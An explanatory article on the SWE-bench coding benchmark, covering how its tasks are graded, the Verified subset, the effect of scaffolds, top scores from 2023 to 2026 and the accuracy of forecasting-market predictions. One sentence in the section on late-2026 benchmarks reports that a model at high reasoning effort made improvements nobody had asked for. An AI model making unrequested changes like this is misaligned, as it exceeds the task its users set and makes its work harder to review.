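# Forecasts of SWE-bench scores compared with realized progress

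## What is SWE-bench, and what does a forecast of its score predict?

SWE-bench is a benchmark, a fixed set of test problems, that measures whether an AI system can repair faults in real software. Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) built it from 2,294 problems that users of 12 open-source Python projects had reported and developers had fixed. A system's score, or solve rate, is the percentage of problems for which its own fix passes the project's tests. The best model of 2023, Anthropic's Claude 2, solved 1.96%. As scores climbed from 2024 on, people began to use prediction platforms, a survey of 421 respondents and published scenarios of AI progress to forecast the top score. Those forecasts need to be judged with some care because "the SWE-bench score" can mean several different numbers.

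### One task, from report to grade

SWE-bench's tasks come from GitHub, a website where many open-source projects keep their code. A user who finds a fault can report it in an "issue". A developer can then propose a change to the code in a "pull request", which the project's maintainers merge if they accept it. Jimenez and colleagues collected about 90,000 pull requests and selected those that had been merged, resolved an issue and changed the project's test files. They then ran the tests before and after each fix, and kept only the pull requests that made at least one failing test pass.

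One surviving task comes from astropy, a library for astronomers. Astropy reads data tables in a format called QDP, in which a command such as READ SERR 1 2 marks columns that come with measurement errors. According to the issue, astropy crashes when the command is in lower case. The QDP program accepts upper or lower case, and many people type these files by hand. The issue includes a two-line file that triggers the crash.

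A system under test gets the issue text and the repository (the project's whole body of code) as it stood before the human fix. Finding the right place to edit is a large part of the work, since the average repository in the set has 438,000 lines. Claude 2 had an easier version of this task because the researchers gave it the files that the human developer had edited. It returned a patch (a list of lines to remove and add) that changed one line, the pattern that recognises the command, from capitals to lower case. The human developer had instead made the reader ignore case and also accept a lower-case "no" as the mark for a missing value.

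To grade a patch, a program restores the old repository, adds the tests from the human pull request, applies the model's patch and runs the tests. This task has one "fail-to-pass" test, which checks that the patch fixes the bug, and eight "pass-to-pass" tests, which check that everything else still works. A patch gets no credit unless it passes all nine. Claude 2's patch failed the new test and also broke existing ones. The code that reads commands had rejected lower-case commands, and the patch made it reject upper-case ones.

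Other tasks are much easier. One from xarray, a library for labelled data, only requires deleting a stray space from a line of output, and a small model that Jimenez and colleagues trained reproduced the human solution exactly. The median task requires changing about 15 lines in a single function and has one fail-to-pass test and 51 pass-to-pass tests.

Claude 2 wrote its patch in one go, without running any code. Later systems work as agents, in which the model takes an action, receives the result and chooses the next action. In 2024, Anthropic published the log of a typical successful run by its Claude 3.5 Sonnet model. The model looked through the repository, wrote a script that reproduced the fault, edited the source code, ran the script again and submitted its patch after 12 steps. Some other tasks took more than 100 steps. The agent has no access to the grading tests, so a patch can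 pass every check the agent ran and still fail. Maintainers' reviews in METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) showed that a project would not necessarily accept a patch that passes the grading tests.

### From 2,294 tasks to 500

Some of the original tasks were close to impossible. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) gives an example from scikit-learn, a machine-learning library. In the issue, a user reports that a function ignores one of its settings and asks whether they have missed something. The test requires the function to issue a deprecation warning with the exact wording that the developers chose in a discussion the agent cannot read.

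OpenAI therefore worked with the benchmark's creators and 93 Python developers to screen 1,699 randomly chosen tasks. Three developers reviewed each task, rating from 0 to 3 how vague the issue was and how far the tests would reject valid solutions. OpenAI removed a task if any one of them gave it a 2 or 3 on either question. The reviewers flagged 38.3% of tasks for vague descriptions and 61.1% for unfair tests, and the screening removed 68.3% in all. OpenAI concedes that this strict rule probably removed some good tasks. It then chose 500 of the roughly 540 remaining tasks, including as many as possible of those rated at more than an hour's work and picking the rest at random. In a typical task, from the algebra library sympy, a function crashes on the expression (2*x)/(x-1), and the test checks that same expression.

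Most forecasts refer to this subset, SWE-bench Verified. Models score far higher on it than on the full set. OpenAI's GPT-4o, for example, solved 16% of full SWE-bench and 33.2% of Verified. Part of the difference arises because Verified has a larger share of easy tasks. The developers estimated that an experienced engineer would need less than an hour for 77.8% of tasks in the full set, compared with more than 90% in Verified. But solve rates also rose among tasks of similar estimated difficulty, which we would expect if the screening had removed impossible tasks rather than merely hard ones.

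The remaining tasks are mostly small repairs. Brand and Denain (2025), in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, reported that the reviewers rated 39% of the tasks at under 15 minutes, another 52% at under an hour, and only three tasks at over four hours. Nearly half of the tasks come from one project, the web framework Django. Brand and Denain estimated that 5% to 10% of the remaining tasks are faulty. In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting the score, citing flawed tests and contamination (tasks or their solutions appearing in training data) in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026).

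### Which score?

Around the end of 2024, at least three figures could be considered the top score on SWE-bench Verified. AI Digest's forecasting survey started from 55.0%, according to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*. A market on Manifold, a site where users bet play money on future events, listed 62.2% in its background notes (*Top SWE-Bench Verified score in 2025?*). OpenAI had just announced 71.7% for o3, which the public could not use until the following April. Timing explains some of the difference, because the public leaderboard changed during December. The rest depends on whether one counts a company's own figure for an unreleased model. AI Digest's *AI 2025 Forecasts* reports that survey answers submitted after the o3 announcement were generally more bullish.

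The set of tasks can be unclear too. The creator of another Manifold market, *Will an AI SWE model score higher than 50% on SWE-bench*, had to ask traders whether to switch from the full set to Verified after OpenAI released that subset. Scores on Verified don't always cover all 500 of its tasks, either. Epoch AI, a research group that runs its own tests, covers 484 on its *SWE-bench Verified* results page because the other 16 did not run reliably on its machines. OpenAI used 477 for GPT-5, and Anthropic used 489 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. These omissions matter little in practice. Epoch AI calculated that leaving out its 16 tasks would move one model's score from 59.9% to 59.8%.

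The scaffold, the software that lets a model read files, run commands and edit code, matters much more. OpenAI found that GPT-4's score on SWE-bench Lite, an easier 300-task subset, ranged from 2.7% with an early scaffold to 28.3% with the best one. Brand and Denain measured 33% for DeepSeek R1-0528 with their own tools, while its developer reported 57.6% with a different scaffold. Efforts to get better results from a model, such as improving its scaffold or prompts or using more computation, are called elicitation. A forecast of the top score is therefore partly a forecast of how much elicitation someone will do.

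One way to spend more for a higher score is to run the model several times on each task and submit the most promising patch. Suppose a model solves a certain task half the time and its attempts are independent. The chance that at least one of five attempts succeeds is then 1 − 0.5⁵, or about 97%. Real gains are smaller because the right patch must be picked without seeing the grading tests. If the grading tests are used to pick the patch, the resulting score is called pass@k. It is a poor guide to practical use, since an engineer fixing a new bug has no such tests. Parallel attempts are also expensive. Augment Code reports in *#1 open-source agent on SWE-Bench Verified by combining Claude 3.7 and O1* that it tried simple voting among attempts and dropped it, judging the extra cost unrealistic for everyday work. Brand and Denain recommend watching the single-attempt score, which is closer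 to what users of coding tools experience.

A model's score also depends on who runs the test. Anthropic reported 49% for its October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The same model scored 38% on *SWE-bench Verified*, a leaderboard on which a Princeton team reproduces results itself. The benchmark's official site has a full leaderboard, which accepts any kind of system, including ones that combine many attempts, and a "Bash Only" view, which puts every model in the same minimal scaffold. Even in the Bash Only view, results from versions 1 and 2 of the scaffold are not necessarily comparable. Epoch AI's scores rose significantly in February 2026 when it upgraded its scaffold, test environments and token limits (caps on how much text a model may read and write), although the models had not changed.

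### Three ways to ask the question

Forecasters can predict the score on a given date, the date a given score will be reached, or the probability of reaching a given score by a given date. In February 2025, ten people on the forecasting platform Metaculus answered *What will be the best performance on SWE-bench Verified* (2025), predicting the score for 31 December of that year. Their median was 94.2%, and the middle half of the probability lay between 90.5% and 96.9%. Thirteen forecasters predicted a date in Metaculus' *When will models hit 90% on SWE-Bench (Verified Version)* (2024). Their median was 21 September 2025, and the middle half of the probability ran from March 2025 to July 2026. The Manifold market on passing 50% in 2024 gave a probability.

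A forecaster's median is the value they think the outcome is equally likely to be above or below. Metaculus combines a group's forecasts by taking their median, giving recent forecasts more weight. The median may not be the most likely outcome. In *In what year will AI achieve a score of 95% or higher*, a Manifold market with only five traders, prices implied a 4% chance for 2025, 41% for 2026 and 23% for 2027. The most likely year was 2026, but the cumulative probability doesn't pass 50% until 2027, so the median is 2027.

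The interval around a median is as informative as the median. A range that holds the middle half of the probability should miss the outcome half the time, so a single result outside it is weak evidence of bad judgement. Intervals also let us compare forecasts from questions of different forms. The Metaculus group that forecast the score put a 75% chance on a result above 90.5% by the end of 2025, and therefore at least 75% on reaching 90%. The group that forecast the date put the chance of reaching 90% by the end of 2025 between 50% and 75%. The two groups had different levels of confidence in the same event, which their medians alone would not show.

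A forecast's error can also be measured in percentage points or in time, and the conversion depends on how fast scores are rising. One Manifold trader noted that the top score rose from 54.2% to 62.2% in December 2024. At that rate, a forecast five points too high is about three weeks early. OpenAI later described a rise from 74.9% to 80.9% over six months, and at that rate the same forecast is five months early.

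A forecasting question is scored against its resolution, the official outcome, and the rules for resolution can exclude the highest reported score. *What will be the best performance on SWE-bench Verified*, a Manifold market that copied the survey's question, allowed any scaffold but ruled out pass@k. It also ruled out systems whose computation cost more than the wages of a human doing the same task, and it allowed adjustments to scores that contamination had substantially inflated.

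### Why five points mean more near the top

A percentage has a ceiling, and equal steps in points do not represent equal progress on the way up to it. Going from 50% to 55% on 500 tasks reduces the failures from 250 to 225, a cut of one tenth. Going from 90% to 95% reduces them from 50 to 25, a cut of one half. A common remedy is to convert the solve rate p, written as a fraction, into log-odds:

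log-odds = ln(p / (1 − p))

The fraction p / (1 − p) is the number of solved tasks per failed task, and ln is the natural logarithm.

| Solve rate | Failures out of 500 | Solved per failed task | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 250 | 1 | 0.00 |
| 80% | 100 | 4 | 1.39 |
| 90% | 50 | 9 | 2.20 |
| 95% | 25 | 19 | 2.94 |

On this scale, the step from 90% to 95% is 0.75, while the step from 50% to 55% is only 0.20. Forecasting 88% when the result is 81% is therefore nearly twice as large a miss as forecasting 57% when the result is 50%, although both forecasts are seven points too high.

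Using log-odds assumes that a score of 100% is attainable. If 5% to 10% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified are faulty, as Brand and Denain estimated, a system that wrote a valid fix every time could still score only 90% to 95%, unless its patches happened to meet requirements that the issue doesn't mention. A trader on the Manifold market thought the outcome might depend on the share of faulty tasks, with the top score probably passing 90% if the share was 3% but probably not if it was 7%.

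## How did the top scores move between 2023 and 2026?

The top score on SWE-bench Verified passed 90% on 7 April 2026, when Anthropic reported 93.9% for its Claude Mythos Preview model. Anthropic then reported 96.0% for Claude Opus 5 on 24 July. The top score rose steeply in 2024, more slowly in 2025, and then by 13 points in one step in spring 2026.

The table lists the main entries, most of which come from the companies that built the models. These companies publish test results in launch announcements and in system cards (long reports on a model's abilities and risks). Cognition is the start-up behind Devin, an early coding agent.

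| Date | System | Score | Tasks | Reported by | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oct 2023 | Claude 2 | 1.96% | Full, 2,294 | Jimenez and colleagues | One patch, no code execution |
| Mar 2024 | Devin | 13.86% | Full, random 570 | Cognition | Agent |
| Aug 2024 | GPT-4o | 33.2% | Verified | OpenAI | Best open-source scaffold |
| Oct 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 49.0% | Verified | Anthropic | Own simple scaffold |
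| Dec 2024 | Best leaderboard entry | 29.4% | Full, 2,294 | SWE-bench leaderboard | Agent |
| Dec 2024 | o3 | 71.7% | Verified | OpenAI | Model not yet released |
| Aug 2025 | Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.5% | Verified | Anthropic | Single attempt |
| Aug 2025 | GPT-5 | 74.9% | Verified, 477 of 500 | OpenAI | Single attempt |
| Nov 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 80.9% | Verified | Anthropic | Single attempt |
| Feb 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 80.8% | Verified | Anthropic | Single attempt |
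| Apr 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | 93.9% | Verified | Anthropic | Average of 5 trials; limited access |
| Jun 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 95.0% | Verified | Anthropic | Average of 5 trials; general access |
| Jun 2026 | Claude Mythos 5 | 95.5% | Verified | Anthropic | Average of 5 trials; limited access |
| Jul 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 96.0% | Verified | Anthropic | Average of 5 trials |

In each of the five trials, the model submits one patch per task. Averaging the trials reduces noise in the score but does not raise it the way parallel attempts do.

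### The steep rise of 2024

The first two entries used different methods as well as different models. Claude 2 wrote its patch in one go, using files found by a keyword search, while Devin worked as an agent. Cognition tested Devin on a random quarter of the benchmark, where it solved 79 of 570 tasks. With a sample of that size, chance could have moved the result by almost three percentage points in either direction, much less than the gap between Claude 2's 2% and Devin's 14%. By the end of 2024, the best entry on the full set had reached 29.4%.

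By then most of the attention had moved to Verified. Its scores can't be treated as a continuation of the earlier series, because the switch to the screened tasks alone had doubled GPT-4o's score. But scores on Verified also rose fast. GPT-4o scored 33.2% in August, and Anthropic's Claude model reached 49% ten weeks later. At the start of November, OpenHands, an open-source agent running the same Claude model, reached 53%. In late December the best public agents reached 62.2% and o3 reached 71.7%. Between August and December, failures on the 500 tasks fell from 334 to about 142.

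### How slow was 2025?

Progress in 2025 was very slow when measured from o3. The top single-attempt score rose from 71.7% to 80.9% in eleven months, a gain of 0.51 in log-odds. The gain in the four months from GPT-4o to o3 was 1.63.

That comparison somewhat understates progress in 2025, because nobody outside OpenAI could use o3 in December 2024. The version that OpenAI later released scored 69.1%. Among released models, the top score rose from 53% in November 2024 to 80.9% a year later, a gain of 1.32 in log-odds. Even so, the monthly rate was only about a third of the rate between August and November 2024. Progress slowed, but how much depends on whether the starting point is o3 or the best system then in use.

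The gains came in small steps. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 scored 72.7% in May. Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-5 followed within two days of each other in August, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 77.2% in September. Claude Opus 4.5 reached 80.9% on 24 November, the date given on Codesota's benchmark results page *Claude Opus 4.5*.

The top score then stalled. In February 2026, Opus 4.6 scored a tenth of a point below its predecessor, and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 80.6%. OpenAI stopped reporting Verified scores on 23 February, raising the reasonable question of whether the benchmark could still measure much progress. Six weeks later, Mythos Preview beat the best of these models by 13 points, which showed that 81% was not a hard ceiling.

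### When did the score pass each threshold?

Forecasting questions often ask when scores will reach a round number, and some of the answers depend on whether parallel attempts count. In May 2025, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 4 scored 72.7% with a single attempt and 80.2% with parallel attempts. To get the higher score, Anthropic ran the model several times on each task, discarded patches that broke tests already in the repository, and used a scoring model to choose among the rest. It did not use the grading tests to choose a patch, so the higher score is not pass@k.

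| Verified score | First passed, single attempt | First passed, parallel attempts (if earlier) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | Start of November 2024 (OpenHands, 53%) | |
| 75% | 29 September 2025 (Claude Sonnet 4.5, 77.2%) | 22 May 2025 (Claude Sonnet 4, 80.2%) |
| 80% | 24 November 2025 (Claude Opus 4.5, 80.9%) | 22 May 2025 (Claude Sonnet 4, 80.2%) |
| 85% | 7 April 2026 (Claude Mythos Preview, 93.9%) | |
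| 90% | 7 April 2026 (Claude Mythos Preview, 93.9%) | |
| 95% | 9 June 2026 (Claude Mythos 5, 95.5%) | |

The dates for scores of 75% and above are based on developers' figures for their own models. The 75% date is the most fragile, because GPT-5 scored 74.9% in August and a slightly better scaffold could have made the date seven weeks earlier. The 80% date moves by six months if parallel attempts count, which is easily enough to make an accurate forecast inaccurate.

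The method hardly matters for 85% and 90%, because one model, Mythos Preview, passed both on the same day. Access matters more, because Anthropic offered that model only to selected partners. Anthropic's Opus 4.8 scored 88.6%, and the first generally available model above 90% was Fable 5, which Anthropic released on 9 June 2026 according to its system card and The Decoder's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. In a question restricted to generally available models, the 90% date would therefore be two months later.

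### The jump of spring 2026

The number of failed tasks on SWE-bench Verified fell from 96 with Opus 4.6 in February to about 30 with Mythos Preview in April. This was a gain of 1.30 in log-odds, two and a half times the gain from o3 to Opus 4.5.

Mythos Preview also improved sharply on other benchmarks, so its large gain on the ageing SWE-bench Verified is unlikely to be an accident of that benchmark's 500 tasks. Anthropic reported that the score on SWE-bench Multilingual, which has 300 problems in nine programming languages, rose from 77.8% to 87.3%. On SWE-bench Multimodal, whose issues include screenshots and design sketches, it rose from 27.1% to 59.0%. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, which tests command-line work, it rose from 65.4% to 82%. Anthropic also rescored the models without the Verified tasks that any of them seemed to have memorised, and Mythos Preview kept most of its lead. All these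 figures are Anthropic's own.

Scores rose much more slowly after April because few points remained. The step from 93.9% to 96.0% is about ten tasks, and the half-point gap between Mythos 5 and Opus 5 is two or three. Differences that small are weak evidence of which model is better. Among the harder tests in the same system card, Opus 5 was well ahead of Fable 5 on some and slightly behind on others. Models released after July may have scored above 96.0%, but by four points at most.

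### SWE-bench Pro repeats the pattern

Scale AI built SWE-bench Pro as a harder version of SWE-bench. Its tasks also come from the history of real projects, but they require larger changes, usually to several files. The public set has 731 tasks in Python, Go, TypeScript and JavaScript, and Scale AI drew further tasks from private repositories.

This benchmark remained a hard test for less than a year. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, the top score on the public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. Reported scores were 51.6% for Opus 4.5, 53.4% for Opus 4.6 and 57.7% for GPT-5.4. Mythos Preview then reached 77.8% in April 2026, and Anthropic reported 80.3% for Mythos 5 and 80.0% for Fable 5 in June. (The Decoder's launch report gives the 80.3% to Fable 5.) Opus 5 scored slightly lower in July, at 79.2%, although it had the higher score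 on Verified.

Part of the early rise probably came from better scaffolds. GPT-5 scored the 23.3% in a general-purpose research scaffold. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a research non-profit, later tested models both in a scaffold with only a command line and in Codex, OpenAI's own coding agent. CAIS's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* reports that GPT-5.4 scored about 4 points higher in Codex than in the command-line scaffold, and GPT-5 about 25 points higher. If GPT-5 had first been tested in Codex, the starting score would likely have been well above 23% and the eight-month rise smaller.

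The scaffold can even change which model is ahead. GPT-5.4 led Opus 4.6 on Pro by about four points in their developers' figures, but when CAIS ran both in the same command-line scaffold, Opus 4.6 led by 56.7% to 50.5%. Opus 4.7's lead over GPT-5.5 is also disputed. The two models came out within two weeks of each other and scored 64.3% and 58.6%. A blogger argued in *Incomparable SWE-bench Pro Scores* that this lead was not real, because Anthropic had flagged some tasks as possibly memorised but left them in the headline figure.

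OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as the replacement for SWE-bench Verified in February 2026, but withdrew the recommendation on 8 July, according to The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests*. An automated filter had marked 286 of Pro's 731 tasks as suspect. OpenAI had those tasks checked by investigator agents working under a researcher, who judged 200 broken, and separately by software engineers, five per task, who judged 249 broken. It then estimated that about 30% of all Pro tasks were broken.

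Scores above 70% were still possible because models can pass some of the broken tasks. Mythos 5 scored 80.3%, so it must have passed more than 50 of the 200 broken tasks, since the other tasks account for only 73% of the set. Some broken tasks are too easy because their tests let incomplete fixes pass. Others require details missing from the task description, which a model may guess or remember. The 80.3% score could therefore overstate or understate the model's skill.

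### What do laboratories report in late 2026?

In its July system card for Opus 5, Anthropic left Verified out of the summary table and mentioned the 96.0% score only in the text below. It kept Pro in the table, although OpenAI had abandoned that test two weeks earlier. The table also included newer tests such as DeepSWE, a set of 113 long tasks written from scratch so that no solution would already be online. Opus 5 scored 68.8% on DeepSWE, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 72.7%.

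By late November, comparisons between new models could do without either benchmark. Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2.1* (2026), the launch post for the company's own coding model, has neither Verified nor Pro in its tables. These are the main coding results it lists for three leading models, in per cent:

| Benchmark | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6.2 Sol | Gemini 4 Neon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 4.1 | 65.8 | 61.5 | 65.2 |
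| FrontierCode 2.0 | 47.3 | 43.8 | 46.2 |
| ProgramBench | 65.0 | 66.0 | 45.0 |
| SWE-Atlas QA | 77.4 | 61.3 | 71.8 |
| SWE Marathon v1.2 | 73.1 | 68.8 | 58.1 |

Several of these tests measure something that SWE-bench does not. In ProgramBench, a model has to rebuild a program's source code from the compiled program and its documentation. Cognition's FrontierCode grades the quality of a patch as well as whether it works. Opus 5 did best on FrontierCode at a medium setting for reasoning effort, because with more effort it tended to make improvements that nobody had asked for and lost points for them. SWE-bench would not have penalized those extra edits as long as the patch passed the tests.

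*ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Pigott, 2026) moved further from the original design. Working engineers wrote its 100 tasks, which cover 87 projects and 11 programming languages. The median reference solution changes 471 lines, compared with about 15 for a task in full SWE-bench. The grader gives partial credit. Opus 5.5 leads with 67.3%, followed by GPT-6 Astra with 63.7%, but the difference is not statistically significant. Scores are low partly because Pigott chose the final tasks for being difficult for current models. The models are also unreliable on these tasks. On 80 of the 100 tasks, no model got full credit in all five of its runs.

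Companies have also begun to quote scores from tests that outsiders cannot check. *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) gives the example of OpenAI's "Expert-SWE (Internal)", on which GPT-5.5 scored 73.1% and GPT-5.4 scored 68.5%. OpenAI disclosed nothing about the tasks or how it vetted them, and gave no results for other companies' models. A private test is less likely to leak into training data, but outsiders cannot use it to check whether a forecast was right.

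The public successors pose a different problem for forecasters because they keep changing. Terminal-Bench went from version 2.0 in April 2026 to 4.1 in November, and FrontierCode from 1.1 in July to 2.0. Opus 5 scored 53.4% on the main set of the old FrontierCode and Opus 5.5 scored 47.3% on the new one, but the lower score does not mean that Opus 5.5 is worse. Verified has faults, but it has had the same 500 tasks since August 2024, so a forecast made in one year can still be compared with a result from the next.

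## How accurate were Metaculus and Manifold?

Forecasters on Metaculus and Manifold mostly overestimated progress in 2025, and the few who traded on when a model would score 95% then underestimated it in 2026. Their central forecasts for the end of 2025 were off by 1 to 13 percentage points. Most questions had between 5 and 25 participants, so a few people could change a forecast substantially. In 2024, some outcomes depended more on the choice of test set than on model progress.

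### How the two sites arrive at a forecast

On Metaculus, each forecaster draws a probability curve over the possible scores or dates. Metaculus hides the group's combined forecast when a question first opens, so that early forecasts do not sway later ones. Forecasters stake no money but earn points for accuracy. An old forecast keeps counting, with less and less weight, until the forecaster updates or withdraws it.

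A Manifold forecast is the price of a share that pays one mana, a play currency, if an outcome occurs. A trader who believes the outcome has a 60% chance can buy shares at 0.50 mana and expect to gain 0.10 on each. Such purchases raise the price until traders no longer expect to gain from them, which is why people treat the price as a probability. If no other trader has offered to take the opposite side of a bet, an automated market maker takes it, using a pool of mana set aside for that market. When the pool is small, a modest bet moves the price a lot. A market's creator decides how it resolves, and moderators overrule the creator only in exceptional cases.

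The busiest SWE-bench market discussed below had 51 traders, and the largest Metaculus group had 25 forecasters. According to *Predicting the future with the power of the internet*, the script of a video that Manifold sponsored, markets with little activity are usually less accurate, and Manifold's graph of its track record includes only markets with at least 15 traders. Several of the SWE-bench markets had fewer than 15 traders.

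Manifold's prices for different score thresholds were sometimes inconsistent. In April 2025, the 26 traders in *AI resolves at least X% on SWE-bench without any assistance, by 2028?* put a 95% chance on a score of at least 50% and a 97% chance on a score of at least 60%. Any system that reaches 60% has also reached 50%, so the chance of reaching 60% can't be higher. A companion market covered models that are told which files to edit, and its prices had a larger error of the same kind. By November 2025, its 21 traders put a 72% chance on reaching 80% and a 77% chance on reaching 85%. Each threshold in these markets trades at its own price, and a trader gains little by correcting a small gap that will take two years to pay out. Differences of a few points between Manifold prices are therefore not worth interpreting.

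### 2024: which test set counted?

The Metaculus question with the most forecasters, *What will be the best score on the SWE-Bench (unassisted) benchmark before 2025?* (2024), covered the full set of 2,294 tasks. "Unassisted" means that the system has to find the files to edit itself. The question opened on 24 March 2024, the month Cognition announced a score of 13.86% for Devin. When it closed at the end of the year, 25 people had made forecasts. Their median was 30.9%, with an interquartile range of 29.4% to 34.8%, and the question resolved at 29.4%.

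The closing forecast's error of 1.5 points is weak evidence of foresight, because the question was easy by late December. A top score cannot normally fall, so the forecasters only had to read the leaderboard and judge whether a better system would appear in the last few days. The bottom of their range was almost identical to the final score, which suggests that they did this and allowed for a late improvement that never came. The group's 59.1 Metaculus points are slightly better evidence. Metaculus averages accuracy over the whole period in which a question is open, and an uninformative forecast earns zero, so the group's earlier forecasts were probably of some use too.

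On Manifold, 16 people traded on *Will an AI SWE model score higher than 50% on SWE-bench*, which covered scores in 2024. The creator asked traders about switching to SWE-bench Verified, because every task there was supposed to be solvable, and promised to keep the full set if most of them objected. The market resolved NO on 1 January 2025. That was clearly right on the full set, where the best entry was more than 20 points short. On Verified, the top score had been above 50% since the start of November, so the market would have resolved YES. The stakes were tiny, as the most successful trader made 41 mana and every new user starts with 1,000. The market is also hard to use as evidence about forecasters, because a price favoring NO could reflect doubts about the models or a belief that the creator would keep the full set.

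The same uncertainty seems to have affected Manifold's *SOTA on a SWE-bench (Unassisted) in October 2024*, where SOTA ("state of the art") means the top score. On 20 September 2024, with three weeks to go, its 24 traders gave a 70% chance to a score between 35% and 60%, and 26% to a score between 15% and 35%. The market was to be resolved using "the SWE-bench leaderboard", but the description didn't specify which one. The top score on the full set was well below the favored range, and was still only 29.4% at the end of December. The 70% probability makes much more sense if traders expected Verified scores to count, since OpenAI had already reported 33.2% on Verified for GPT-4o in August.

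Traders in that market also disagreed about which results to trust. One commenter wanted to count Genie, a system from the start-up Cosine, based on the company's own technical report, and said that this raised the score to beat to 30%. The top entry on the full leaderboard at the end of the year was 29.4%, so Genie's result can't have been on it. Another trader dismissed the leaderboard's entries as fake and bet on a score below 15%, although the leaderboard had already passed that level. The market's creator then asked which source this trader would accept instead.

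Traders had a similar argument about Devin in the market on scores by 2028. One called Devin's 14% score misleading because Cognition had tested it on a subset that contained only pull requests. Others pointed out that every SWE-bench task comes from a pull request. In the companion market, Manifold's *AI resolves at least X% on SWE-bench WITH assistance, by 2028?*, traders added that Cognition had drawn its subset at random and that the benchmark's creators had tested GPT-4 the same way. The complaint was mistaken, but the creator of the first market still waited before resolving the lowest thresholds, to make sure the result was legitimate.

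The word "assisted", meaning that the model is told which files to edit, caused more confusion. The creator of Manifold's *SOTA on a SWE-bench (Assisted) in October 2024* first said that the market would resolve the same way as the unassisted one if there were no new assisted entries, but withdrew this when a trader explained the difference. The 13 traders gave a 47% chance to a score between 15% and 35%, and rated 75% to 90% slightly more likely than 35% to 60%. A longer-running market, Manifold's *AI resolves at least X% on SWE-bench assistance, by 2025?*, had 20 traders in September 2024 and prices of 90% for a score of at least 20%, 46% for at least 40% and 16% for at least 80%. The best assisted score listed in its description was 4.8%. By then, developers had little reason to enter the assisted category, because their agents could search the repository themselves. These prices are almost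 useless for judging how well people predicted AI progress.

### When would scores reach 75% and 90%?

Nine people forecast the date of a 75% score in Metaculus' *When will models hit 75% on SWE-Bench* (2024). The question opened on 16 August 2024. The words "Verified version" were later added to its title, which made 75% much easier to reach. On 22 February 2025, the median forecast was 29 July 2025.

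The forecast date was two months too early if only single attempts count, and two months too late if parallel attempts also count. Either way, the forecast was fairly good for one made five months ahead.

Nearly a quarter of the probability was on dates that had already passed, though, which helped the median. The group put 7.8% on dates before 14 August 2024, when the question did not yet exist, and a quarter in total on dates up to 23 February 2025, the day after this snapshot. No reported score had reached 75% by then. Presumably some forecasters had drawn their curves months earlier and never updated them. Without the probability on past dates, the median would have been later, perhaps later than the actual result.

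On 22 February 2025, the median forecast of the 13 forecasters on Metaculus's 90% question was 21 September 2025. The actual date was 7 April 2026, six and a half months later but still within the group's middle range.

By September 2025 the estimate had moved to January 2026, and the error had halved to about three months, mainly because there was less time left. The forecasters had not become much better at judging the pace of progress, since both times they expected 90% to arrive in little more than half the time it took. In February they expected it to take seven months and it took more than thirteen. In September they expected it to take about four more months and it took about seven.

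Manifold's prices moved in the same direction. In July 2025, traders put a 50% chance on an agent solving 90% of SWE-bench "by 2026" and 69% on "by 2027", according to a list of related questions on Manifold. The "by 2026" price had fallen to 8% by December 2025, so traders evidently took the phrase to mean before 2026 began. That price was moving toward the right answer, but only after slow progress in the autumn had made the answer obvious. The 69% was a good forecast if SWE-bench Verified counts, but neither market's title specifies a version of SWE-bench.

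Metaculus also had a question on reaching 97.5%, which would have helped show how high people thought scores could go. Only one person made a forecast, and Metaculus annulled the question in November 2024, less than two months after it opened. Metaculus annuls a question when a flaw in its wording or assumptions makes it impossible to settle fairly, and nobody gains or loses points.

### The top score at the end of 2025

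More people forecast the top Verified score for the end of 2025 than any other SWE-bench result. Most of them were answering a question copied from AI Digest's survey. The official result, reported by Epoch AI, was 80.9%.

The oldest forecast was also one of the most accurate. On 21 December 2024, about a year before the deadline, the median in Metaculus' *What will be the best performance on SWE-bench Verified by December 31st* was 79.8%, which was 1.1 points too low. Five people had answered. OpenAI had announced o3's score of 71.7% that same week, so some of the five may not have accounted for it and may have started from a score nearer 55% or 62%. If so, they started too low but overestimated the rise, and the two errors cancelled out.

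Two months later, two other groups were much more optimistic. Manifold had opened a version of the question with cash prizes, but froze it on 12 February 2025 because it was closing all its cash markets. By then, 15 traders had put the chance of a score of 90% or more at 29%. The Harvard AI Safety Student Team ran its own copy of the question on Metaculus from 9 to 17 February, and its ten forecasters put the chance above 75%. Both groups had access to the same leaderboard in the same week.

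The table lists these forecasts with two later ones. Two of the Manifold markets used score ranges, so their central values are rough estimates that assume probability is spread evenly within each range. The figure for the market from around July is Manifold's own expected value.

| Date of forecast | Site | People | Forecast | Central value | Error in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 21 Dec 2024 | Metaculus | 5 | Middle half 74.5% to 85.4% | 79.8% | −1.1 |
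| 12 Feb 2025 | Manifold, cash prizes | 15 | 24% on a score of 75–85%, 58% on 85% or more | About 86% | About +5 |
| 17 Feb 2025 | Metaculus, Harvard students | 10 | Middle half 90.5% to 96.9% | 94.2% | +13.3 |
| Around July 2025 | Manifold, separate market | 17 | 37% on 70–84%, 54% on 85–95% | 85.4% | +4.5 |
| 29 Oct 2025 | Manifold, play money | 51 | 59% on 75–85%, 36% on 85% or more | About 83% | About +2 |

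From February, the probability that Manifold traders gave to the correct band, 75% to 85%, rose steadily, from 24% in the cash market to 59% in the play-money version eight months later. According to Metaculus, the last estimate on its original question was 81.8%, less than a percentage point too high.

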